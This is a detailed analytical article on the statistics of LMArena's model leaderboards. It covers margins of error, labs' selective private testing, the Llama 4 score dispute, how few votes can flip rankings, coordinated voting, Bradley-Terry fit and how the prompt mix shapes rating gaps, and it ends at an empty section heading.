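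Bootstrapping the ranks directly works badly when models are truly tied. If three models tie for second through fourth place, a correct interval for any of them must include all three places. In simulations with such ties, Neuhof and Benjamini found that bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 66% of the time, compared with 98% for Holm's method.

### Decided gaps can be small, and undecided ones large

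With enough votes, almost any gap becomes larger than the noise. If two models had a million votes each, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 1 point. A 5-point lead would then be beyond reasonable doubt, but the leader's expected score would still be only 50.7%. On the November board, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 leads Moonshot's Kimi K3 by 13 ± 6 points, a lead that is clearly real but amounts to about 52 wins in 100.

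It therefore helps to convert both ends of a gap's interval into win probabilities. Carbon's expected score against Argon lies between 49.4% and 52.6%, so voters have at most a slight preference between the two. That is enough for a user choosing between them to know, though Google may care which of its models is first. In web development, Fable 5.2's expected score against Carbon lies between 54.7% and 60.9%, and even the low end is a noticeable preference.

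A gap smaller than its margin of error doesn't show that two models are equal. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, a reply to critics of the platform, discusses scores of 1,069 and 1,054 with margins of error of around 20 to 27 points. It correctly describes the difference as "within the expected statistical noise". But the 15-point gap has a margin of about 34 points, so the votes are also compatible with a true gap of nearly 50 points, which would mean the higher-rated model wins about 57 times in 100.

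## What errors do the published intervals leave out?

Arena's intervals cover only sampling error, the variation that comes from which votes were collected. They are calculated as if voters are honest, labs don't choose which of their scores to publish, and the model people voted on is the one they can use. Each of these assumptions has failed at some point, and the published intervals did not widen to reflect it.

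Most of these errors shift a gap by 5 to 20 points. An error of 50 points is plausible when a lab tunes a model to Arena's voters, when it enters a different model from the one it releases, or when organised voters push a model that has few votes.

### Picking the best of ten

A lab can test several versions of a model privately on Arena and release the one that scores highest. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions, each with a margin of ±10 points, like Carbon's, so that their scores differ only by luck. A margin of ±10 means a standard error of 5.1 points, and the highest of ten normally distributed scores averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The winner's score will therefore be about 8 points too high on average. If Google had picked Carbon this way, luck alone could account for its 7-point lead over Argon.

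The table shows how many points the best of several equally good versions gains from luck.

| Versions tested | Margin ±20 | Margin ±10 | Margin ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 | 23 | 11 | 6 |

The winner's interval is also no longer a 95% interval. Each version has a 2.5% chance of scoring too high by more than its margin of error, so the chance that none of the ten does is 0.975^10, or 78%. With 27 versions, that chance falls to about 50%.

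New votes correct the error because the original luck doesn't carry over to them. If Arena pools old and new votes, an 8-point error falls to 4 points once the model has as many new votes as old ones, and to 2 points once it has three times as many. Counting only the new votes would remove the error at once. Arena did this for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, when it recalculated the model's scores on four boards from votes cast on or after 1 July.

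Luck inflates the winner's score most when all ten versions are equally good. If their true ratings instead vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will score about 17 points above the average version, and 14 of those points will reflect a true difference in rating. Fresh votes won't remove those 14 points, and Arena and its critics disagree about whether such a gain is a distortion.

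### The dispute over private testing

The best-known criticism is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025), which examined records of 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of those models less often than its rivals.

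To count private versions, the team collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. This method is imperfect because models sometimes name the wrong developer. The team attributed 27 private versions to Meta, 10 to Google and one to the startup Reka. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. The team found none from academic labs.

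It is less clear how much such testing raises a model's rating. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives two different results. The summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and the main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that the result depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose. Its own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

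The arithmetic supports LMArena on this point. Choosing the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions, with 3,000 votes each, should give a gain of 14 points without ties, or 12 if 30% of battles are ties. A 50-point gain from 20 versions would require the scores to have a standard deviation of 27 points, but with 3,000 votes each the standard error is only about 6. Most of the simulated gain must therefore come from real differences between the versions.

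*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note defending Arena, adds that the error grows only logarithmically with the number of versions and shrinks as votes accumulate. Both points are right, but the note also calls the effect "negligible", even though eleven points is more than Carbon's lead over Argon and nearly half the gap between first and tenth place on the November board.

The critics also ran a test on Arena itself. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena attributed this gap to noise (it gives the lower score as 1,054), and the gap is well within the margin of error. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is 38 ± 34 points, so it probably reflects some real difference. This shows that a lab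 with two good candidates can gain several places by letting Arena's voters choose, though one pair of models can't show how large such differences usually are.

LMArena replies that helping labs find their best model is "a good thing", and that any provider may test as many versions as Arena has capacity for. It says its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. The argument about finding the best model is reasonable for a reader who only wants to know how much people on Arena like the released model, but weaker for one comparing two labs' abilities. A lab that tests 27 versions gets the one that best suits Arena's voters, and that advantage may not carry over to other uses.

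### Llama 4, a score for a different model

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. That score was enough for second place. The NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an unnamed provider that tested 27 private variants before making one model public in second place.

The downloadable version was different, and it ranked 32nd when Arena tested it a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, attributed reports of uneven quality to hosting services that were still adjusting their setups and denied that Meta had trained on test sets.

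Even a perfectly accurate interval around the experimental version's score of 1,417 would not have applied to the released version. The Decoder gives the drop in ranks rather than points, and notes that many models were only marginally apart. But the first ten places on the November 2026 board span 26 points, so a fall of 30 places probably amounts to more than 50 points.

In the statement that Willison reproduced, Arena promised to update its policies. Under the current policy, a lab that wants a score shown before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Labs must also keep a listed model available for at least 30 days, and they can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

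The rules on private testing have changed less. In its reply to the critics, LMArena said it planned to mark a score "provisional" if a lab had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. The "preliminary" tag introduced in September 2025 is broader, because it applies to every model first tested anonymously, but the policy requires only "enough" fresh votes. Singh and colleagues had wanted a strict limit, such as three versions at a time, and permanent publication of every score, but Arena adopted neither. Labs can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want.

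### Who gets the battles, and the prompts

Arena doesn't show all models equally often. In early 2025, Singh and colleagues found days on which a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while Reka's highest share was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

Extra battles narrow a model's interval but don't raise its rating. They may give the lab an advantage through data, because a lab that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to the model. The critics estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. More private versions also bring in more prompts. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three.

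LMArena disputed the critics' figure for open models, saying they accounted for 40.9% of battles, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with downloadable weights but more restrictive terms, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

To test how much training on Arena data might help, the critics trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of these comparisons, respectively. The gain from the first copy to the last is about 200 Elo points. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

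LMArena replied that the test used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so it is weak evidence about votes on the live site. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect. The test also started from a small model with no Arena data, whereas leading labs already have plenty of conversations to train on. Still, Arena's prompts are partly predictable. 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A lab that trains for Arena's users could plausibly gain tens of points, and new votes would not remove the gain, because new voters would like the answers as much as earlier voters did.

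### How few votes decide first place?

Some leaderboard positions depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Testing every set is infeasible, because the 57,477 votes in their Arena data contain about 1.65 billion possible pairs alone.

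Their method gives each vote a weight of 1 and calculates how quickly the gap between two models changes as that weight falls towards 0. It then deletes the votes with the largest effect and refits the ratings. The refit confirms that deleting those votes changes the leader, but the method may miss a smaller set of votes whose deletion would also do so.

Removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those votes, the 1106 version had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have the most influence because they are so unlikely under the Bradley-Terry model.

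*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, May 2026) extended the method to added and reversed votes. On Arena data of the same size, changing the leader took deleting five votes, reversing three or adding nine. The two teams' results for several platforms are below. In MT-bench, experts compared six models on 80 carefully written questions.

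| Votes from | Total votes | Deletions (Huang) | Share of total | Deletions (Oyarhoseini) | Reversals (Oyarhoseini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 5 | 3 |
| Arena, text, with AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% | 9 | 6 |
| Arena, images | about 29,850 | 28 | 0.09% | 50 | 25 |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 179 | 12 |
| Arena, search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | – | – |
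| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 | 46 |

The counts for web development differ tenfold, so none of these numbers should be taken as the exact minimum.

MT-bench's small number of models can explain much of why it is sturdier, and is a simpler explanation than the expert judges and careful questions that Huang and colleagues suggest. Each of its six models takes part in about a third of all battles, whereas the average is about 3% for the 64 models in the Arena text data. The votes that matter for any one pair are therefore a much smaller share of the total in Arena. The rest of the difference depends mainly on how far apart the top two models are, and the researchers found that small gaps were the easiest to overturn.

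The two versions of GPT-4 had nearly equal ratings. For a model with n battles against equal opponents, deleting one loss adds about 347/n points to its rating, and deleting a loss to a far weaker model adds up to twice as much. Even if GPT-4-1106-preview had only 3,000 battles, deleting two such losses would add about half a point. Any reasonable interval would already have shown the two models as tied.

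By the same arithmetic, moving Carbon's rating by 5 points would take about 60 deleted losses or 30 reversed votes out of its 4,262, and moving it by 50 points would take about 300 reversals. Thirty votes are 0.7% of Carbon's total, which is a more useful comparison than their share of the 9.2 million votes on the text board.

Intervals offer some protection. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked of two neighbouring models had to end up with its entire interval above the other's. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but still only 19 deletions for the models ranked 22nd and 23rd in the Arena text data. But all these votes were chosen for their effect. When the researchers changed 30 votes at random, the overall ranking barely moved. The results are a good reason to distrust a lead of a point or two, but they don't add a new source of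 error to a gap well outside its margin.

Removing a whole model has wider effects. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the Arena text data, along with its battles (6.2% of the total), 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. This matters because Arena often retires models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. Arena now publishes a list of retired models and keeps their old battles in the calculation, so retiring a model doesn't suddenly remove data as the deletion experiment did. But a retired model is not matched against newer ones, so its rating depends increasingly on indirect comparisons and older prompts.

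### Careless and dishonest votes

Some people vote without reading the answers. If 10% of votes were random, a true gap of 100 points would shrink to about 90, and Carbon's 24-point lead over Fable 5.2 to about 22. Random votes shrink the gaps between all models, so on average they don't favour any model, but they can still change the order of models with close ratings. Huang and colleagues summarize a study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks.

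Coordinated voting is more dangerous because all the errors are in the same direction. Huang and colleagues also cite a finding by Min and colleagues that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of Arena's ranking. The effect depends on how many votes the favoured model already has. Against equal opponents, about 60 extra wins would raise Carbon by 5 points, and about 700 would raise it by 50. Claude Opus 4.6, which has 84,188 votes, would need more than 1,200 extra wins to gain 5 points.

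These figures apply only if Arena counts all the planted votes. Arena tries to prevent this by limiting how many votes it accepts from one internet address and using tests to block bots, in addition to the filters for repeated prompts, revealed identities and anomalous voters. The Arena changelog doesn't list how many votes the filter for anomalous voters removes, although that filter is the most relevant to careless or organised voting. In January 2026 Arena began applying its filters more consistently across all votes. The rankings changed very little, although Arena warned of larger shifts for models and boards with few votes.

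The identity filter is also limited, because research that Huang and colleagues cite found that a determined voter can often tell which model wrote an answer without asking. An undetected campaign would have to be very large to matter for a model with tens of thousands of votes. A smaller one could matter for a newly released model, which may have only one or two thousand votes when its rank attracts the most attention.

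## Does one number per model predict who beats whom?

One rating per model could give the wrong odds for a particular pair even if every vote on Arena were honest and every model had millions of votes. A board of 427 models has 90,951 possible pairs, each with its own win probability, but the Bradley-Terry model describes them all with only 426 free parameters. It assumes that rating gaps add up, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, whether or not voters have compared A and C directly.

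This rule is the two-option case of the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under the axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. The economist Gérard Debreu objected a year later, and *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) gives the usual version of his objection, which uses buses. In this example, half of all travellers prefer red buses to blue ones, and two equally popular companies run the red buses. The axiom predicts that each red company and the blue buses will get a third of the travellers, so two thirds will ride a red bus even though only half prefer red.

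The Bradley-Terry model also rules out cycles. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, defines the minimal condition: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Rock, paper, scissors violates this condition, so no three ratings can describe its results.

### Three models that don't fit on one scale

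Rating gaps can fail to add up even without a cycle. Suppose B is a new version of C, and A comes from another lab. Voters who see B next to C notice the improvements, so B wins 64% of those battles, a gap of 100 points. The two versions look much alike when compared with A, which beats each of them 52.9% of the time, a gap of 20 points. Adding A's lead over B to B's lead over C would put A 120 points ahead of C, but A's battles against C put it only 20 points ahead.

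A computer will still fit three ratings to these results. Which ratings it finds depends on how often each pair met:

| Share of battles between B and C | Fitted gap between B and C | Fitted gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | A leads by 20 |
| One third | B leads by 66 | B leads by 13 |
| One half | B leads by 79 | B leads by 19 |

(A's battles with B and with C share the rest equally.)

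In the last two rows B ranks above A, even though A wins most of their battles. More votes in the same proportions wouldn't change the ranking. The example is adapted from *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), which proves that ratings can fit the head-to-head gaps exactly only if those gaps sum to zero around every loop of models. Here the gaps from A to B to C and back to A sum to 20 + 100 − 20 = 100 points.

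Arena hasn't always paired models equally often. LMSYS at first concentrated votes on pairs of models with similar performance, and Bakshi and colleagues note that a new model was often paired with its predecessor just after launch. Arena's current weighting gives rare pairings more influence, which makes the ratings less sensitive to how often each pair was compared, though they still depend on which models are on the leaderboard.

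An extreme case is a ranking based on a single opponent. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo judge 20 models against one another, then ranked the models by their win rates against each of the 20 in turn. Only 20% of the models held the same place in all 20 rankings. A Bradley-Terry ranking fitted to all the pairs agreed better with Arena's ranking than rankings based on one opponent did, so a wide range of opponents helps.

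### Battles between relatives

Versions B and C in the example exaggerate a real pattern. Bakshi and colleagues labelled each pair of models in their 1.8 million votes as two versions of one model, two sizes of one generation, two generations from one lab, or unrelated. They then fitted the usual ratings, plus a multiplier for each kind of related pair that stretches or shrinks the rating gap. A multiplier of 1.37 means votes are as one-sided as the Bradley-Terry model would predict if the gap were 37% larger.

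| Relation | Pairs | Multiplier, ties dropped (95% interval) | Multiplier, ties as half-wins | Multiplier in 2025 votes, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Generations from one lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.06 | 1.17 |

For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, which corresponds to a gap of 105 rating points. Their results against shared opponents imply a win rate of only 60.3%, or a gap of 73 points.

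One explanation is that models from the same family tend to do well and badly on the same prompts. These shared variations cancel when a voter compares two such models, so a small difference in average strength decides more of the battles. If the chance variation in two versions' answers has a correlation of 0.47, and unrelated models' answers have none, the multiplier is 1/√(1 − 0.47), or 1.37. Similar wording also seems to contribute. In the 2025 votes, similarity in wording predicted the effect so well that family labels added little, though the labels still mattered in the 2024 votes. Votes alone can't separate these explanations from differences between voters.

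The pattern held in most of the team's checks. They compared each pair's direct result with the result implied by shared opponents, using separate votes for each. The two agreed almost perfectly for unrelated pairs, with a slope of 0.99, but the slope was 1.28 for versions of the same model. Giving every model a new rating each week barely changed the multipliers, so changes over time don't explain them. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other showed no effect (0.99). The multipliers also stayed above 1 for English prompts, coding prompts and all other prompts.

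How ties are counted makes the biggest difference. Related models tie more often, and counting those ties as half-wins lowers the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.19. The 2025 votes are also weaker evidence because there are only about 136,000 of them. Together, their three multipliers differ clearly from 1, but each one alone is uncertain.

### A correction that hardly moves the leaderboard

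Bakshi and colleagues also tested whether a correction with four to six extra parameters would predict votes better. On votes kept out of the fit, plain ratings put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even, and the correction removed roughly half of that error. Overall accuracy improved by only about 0.1%, and nearly all of that gain came from better predictions of ties. More flexible statistical models with hundreds of parameters did worse.

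Correcting for family relations barely changed the leaderboard. Ratings moved by 2.2 points on average and by at most 8, and no two models from the same family swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between models from different families, so votes within families already had little influence on the ratings.

The correction did not clearly carry over to new models. The researchers fitted it to the 2024 votes, then used it unchanged to predict battles between relatives in the 2025 votes. Its gain in predicting winners was too small to distinguish from zero. In this test and in similar ones on later 2024 releases, the old family multipliers made the predicted odds too lopsided. A single multiplier of about 1.1 for all relatives fitted the newer battles best. For the 2025 votes, even that multiplier could be 1, since resampling whole labs gave an interval from 0.89 to 1.28.

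Arena shows only two answers at a time, so the team tested Luce's axiom directly by having four AI judges choose among two or three answers to 200 Arena prompts. Adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from the original, as the bus example predicts. This raised the odds of an unrelated answer against the original by only about 10%. Within individual prompts, the increase was about 3%, and the evidence didn't rule out zero.

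### How often does a successor win?

A lab that releases a new version of a model usually wants to know how often the new version beats the old one. The rating gap probably understates this. The table converts a gap into the new version's chance of winning, using the plain formula and three of the multipliers above.

| Rating gap | Plain formula | × 1.10 (recent releases) | × 1.19 (versions, ties as half-wins) | × 1.37 (versions, ties dropped) |
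|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52.9% | 53.2% | 53.4% | 53.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% | 57.8% | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 65.3% | 66.5% | 68.8% |

The 1.37 figure applies to updates of the same model, such as the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. For a new generation from the same lab, the estimate was 1.12. A multiplier also doesn't change which model is ahead. If Carbon and Argon count as two sizes of Gemini 4, applying the largest estimate for such pairs raises Carbon's chance of winning from 51.0% to 51.3%.

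Direct battles avoid the problem. In simulations that Bakshi and colleagues based on their 2024 estimates, 300 decisive votes between the old and new versions predicted the win rate about as well as 3,000 votes against other opponents, with a typical error of just under 3 percentage points in both cases. The advantage is smaller if the true multiplier is closer to 1.1.

### Are there cycles among language models?

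Cycles can arise even if every voter is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points to the Condorcet paradox, in which three voters are enough to create a cycle. If one voter ranks the models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B, a two-to-one majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Arena pools the votes of hundreds of thousands of people with different tastes, so cycles would not be surprising.

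The cycles researchers have reported mostly have narrow margins or involve weak models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found none among five text models on Arena. It found one among eight image generators, with win rates of 51%, 52% and 52%. It found another in Arena's 2023 votes, among RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy. It didn't test whether chance could explain these cycles. In every dataset it examined, one model beat all the others, so no cycle included the top model.

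Earlier, *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) reported that a Bradley-Terry ranking kept the majority order in 77% of Arena's triples of models. The other 23% is not an estimate of how common cycles are, because chance can easily reverse the majority between two models that are close or have been compared only a few times. Toyoda also points out that failing to detect a cycle isn't evidence that there is none.

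Counting cycles is a poor way to measure how badly ratings fit. *The Network HHD* (2020) compares two sets of win probabilities. In the first, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 51% of the time. This is a cycle, but the rating gaps around the loop sum to only 21 points. In the second, A beats B and B beats C 99% of the time, but A beats C only 51% of the time. There is no cycle, yet the mismatch is almost 1,600 points.

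Xing measured the mismatch directly, using 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. Even the best-fitting ratings left 4.2% of the variation in head-to-head results unexplained. Chance alone would leave about 2.5% unexplained, and would leave 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time. No single loop of models stood out, but the loops that fit worst involved closely related versions, which fits the finding about related models. After a rough correction for noise, the prediction for one pair is typically off by about 15 rating points, or 2 percentage points of win probability. Counting ties as half-wins weakened the result enough that chance could explain it (p = 0.06).

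Results from AI judges are similar. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo made cyclic choices on 4% to 8% of individual prompts, depending on which three models it compared. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on more than 20%. Averaged over all prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts contained no cycles among the 20 models, but the rating gaps still didn't add up exactly. If they had, one model would have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. It won 72%, a difference of 33 rating points.

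For most pairs, then, the rating gap predicts the winner well and the odds with slight error. An error of 15 points hardly matters when the gap is 100, but it matters a good deal when the gap is 7.

### What if voters become stricter?

A rating also pools votes from different months, and voters' standards can change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only pairs of fixed model versions, such as dated releases and models with downloadable weights. Any change in the verdicts on such a pair should therefore come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

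For the same pair of models, the share of votes in which voters judged both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Stricter voters are the most plausible explanation for the rise. They may have raised their standards or become better at spotting mistakes. Voters with the same network address became stricter by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers who arrived later were stricter from their first recorded vote. Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, which was still 1.57 points a month after adjustments for the prompts' language, subject, difficulty and length, and 1.30 points on easy English prompts. It also continued while Arena's voting page stayed the same. However, a network address isn't always one person,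 and the log doesn't contain the prompts themselves.

Whether this shift affects a rating gap depends on how the ratings treat "both are bad" votes. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share didn't change during 2024. The estimated trend was 0.00 points a month, and the data rule out a change of more than about 2 points over the period. A gap based only on these votes would therefore have stayed the same in 2024. The share did fall in 2023, when there were far fewer votes.

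Under the half-win rule, the shift does not cancel, because the extra "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes and, like other ties, shrink the gap. Suppose the share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56%, about as much as it fell in 2024, while the stronger model still wins 66.5% of them, the average that Chen and colleagues found for that year. The gap shrinks from 82 points to 65, although neither model has changed. If only decisive votes counted, the gap would stay at 119 points.

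Stricter voting of this kind shrinks gaps without reversing them, so it has little effect on the order of models judged in the same months, but it makes the sizes of gaps from different years harder to compare. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes was almost the same in August 2024 (20.6%) as in May 2023 (19.4%), because better models had arrived as standards rose. The shrinkage therefore mainly affects gaps between older models that stayed on the site.

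## How much does the gap depend on the prompts?

A rating gap is calculated from votes on very different prompts. When someone types "hello", two leading models will probably give equally good replies, and each will get about half the votes. But one of them may win nearly every time when people ask for a working program. The overall gap is roughly an average of the two cases, so it depends on how often people send each kind of prompt.

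### A big difference on a few prompts

Suppose two models differ only on a share q of the prompts, where the better model's expected score is w. On all the others they are equally good, so its expected score is one half. Across all prompts, its expected score is

q × w + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5 + q(w − 0.5)

Arena puts 5.5% of its prompts in "Expert", its most demanding category. A model that wins 90% of its battles against another model on those prompts leads it there by 382 points. If the two are evenly matched on all other prompts, the first model's overall expected score is 0.5 + 0.055 × 0.4, or 52.2%, and its overall lead is only 15 points.

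The table applies the formula to several kinds of prompt. SQL is a language for querying databases.

| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Overall lead if 100 points ahead on them | Overall lead if 382 points ahead | Overall lead if it wins every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 0.6% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Expert | 5.5% | 5 | 15 | 19 |
| Mathematics | 6.9% | 7 | 19 | 24 |
| Coding | 25.8% | 25 | 73 | 92 |
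| Hard | 37.3% | 36 | 107 | 136 |

The SQL share comes from *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the Expert share from Arena's changelog, and the other three from LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers mid-2025. The same arithmetic applies to any other rare kind of prompt, including harmful requests.

The formula averages expected scores, not points. Averaging points would give 21 in the Expert example instead of 15, because each extra point adds less to the win probability when the gap is already large. This is another reason why gaps don't always add up. If A leads B by 382 points on Expert prompts only, and B leads C by the same amount, both overall gaps are 15 points. A's overall lead over C is then 19 points, rather than the sum of about 31. A already wins 90% of its Expert battles against B, so it has little room to do better against C, where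 it wins about 99%.

The same overall gap can also describe very different pairs of models. Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon could mean that it wins 51% of battles on every kind of prompt, or that the two are equal on everything except Expert prompts, where Carbon wins 68% and leads by 133 points. The second kind of lead doesn't matter to someone who only wants help with emails, but it probably matters to a chemist.

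### What people ask on Arena

LMArena's figures come from about 140,000 conversations held between 17 April and 25 July 2025. The conversations were in more than 100 languages, and slightly more than half were in English. Besides the categories in the table, 21% of prompts tested whether a model follows detailed instructions, 18% were part of a longer exchange, 13% were long and 12% asked for creative writing. A prompt can belong to several categories, so the shares add up to well over 100%.

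A language model assigns most of these labels, and replacing it changes the published mix. When LMArena switched from Llama 3 70B to DeepSeek V3, the instruction-following share dropped, largely because DeepSeek was stricter. LMArena had checked both models against reference labels, which put a prompt in a category if at least two of four stronger models did. By that standard, about 21% of the prompts DeepSeek labelled hard were not hard, and it missed 40% of the hard prompts. Arena also narrowed the coding category in October 2025 by removing text that merely looked like code, so the 25.8% in the table is probably too high for today's definition.

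The mix of prompts also depends on who uses the site. Scale Labs, which runs a rival voting platform called Showdown, sorted 108,176 battle prompts by the users' professions and found that people in different professions use language models differently. If more programmers used Arena, its rating gaps would change even if every model stayed the same.

### Hard and Expert prompts

Arena first tried to separate difficult prompts from easy ones in May 2024. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes seven yes-or-no criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Llama 3 70B applied them to more than a million prompts, and the 20% or so that met at least six became the Hard category.

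"Hello" meets none of the criteria, and "what is cake" meets one. A request for exact amounts for a home-made nutrient solution to grow lettuce meets six, as does a well-known textbook integral. So "hard" means specific and technical, and today's leading models can answer many such prompts easily. The category still changed the ranking in 2024, when Llama 3 8B, a small model, performed about as well as an early GPT-4 on English prompts overall but dropped sharply on the hard ones.

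The Hard category had grown from 20% of all prompts to about a third by November 2025. The switch from Llama to DeepSeek as the labeller explains some of this, since LMArena's own test suggests that DeepSeek marks about a fifth more prompts as hard. That would only raise the share to 24%, so people are probably asking harder questions too.

Arena then added the much smaller Expert category, which selects prompts for depth of reasoning and specificity. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the general and Expert scores of 139 models on 1 December 2025. In the most striking pair, Claude Opus 4.5 trailed xAI's Grok 4.1 by 5 points on the general board (1,460 to 1,465) but led it by 105 points on the Expert board (1,545 to 1,440). Claude's expected score against Grok was therefore 49% on the general board and 65% on the Expert board. If the general board covers all prompts, Grok must have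 led by about 11 points on the 94.5% of prompts outside the Expert category.

Opus 4.5's 85-point gain was the largest of any model. The median change was a gain of 15 points for models that reason before answering and a loss of 9 for the others. That 24-point difference would raise a model's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to about 53%. There were many exceptions. Opus 4.5 gained more without its reasoning mode than with it, and OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, lost 11 points.

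LMArena concludes that Expert prompts separate the best models more clearly. The head-to-head examples support this, but the median changes don't show that gaps widen in general. If a lower-rated model gains on Expert prompts, its gap to the models above it narrows, and a large enough gain reverses it.

The Expert board also has only 5.5% of the votes, so a model's interval is about 4.3 times as wide. Carbon's 4,262 text votes would include only about 230 on Expert prompts, giving a margin of roughly ±45 points. A 105-point gap would still be detectable with that margin, but most of the gaps between leading models would not.

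### Text and web development have different leaders

In the November snapshot, Fable 5.2 trails Carbon by 24 points on text, which gives it an expected score of 46.5%, but leads by 55 points on web development, where its expected score is 57.9%.

Fable 5.2 used different reasoning settings on the two boards, but that probably explains only part of this 79-point swing, since Claude Opus 4.6's two settings on the text board are just 7 points apart.

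Four other models in IT之家's report have the same setting on both boards, as does Carbon:

| Carbon's lead over | Text | Web development |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (settings differ) | 24 ± 13 | −55 ± 22 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 14 ± 13 | 4 ± 21 |
| Kimi K3 | 39 ± 11 | 110 ± 16 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45 ± 13 | 86 ± 17 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 43 ± 11 | 99 ± 19 |

The three Chinese models at the bottom of the table are two to three times as far behind Carbon on web development as on text. The top ten places also span 81 points on web development, compared with 26 on text. The text gaps are likely smaller because the text board includes many conversations that any leading model can handle, while every web-development prompt asks for a working page.

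The gap between two models corresponds to an expected score, so it can be compared across boards even though the ratings themselves can't. The gaps on two boards describe different kinds of work, and neither is the "true" one.

### How Arena changed the mix in May 2026

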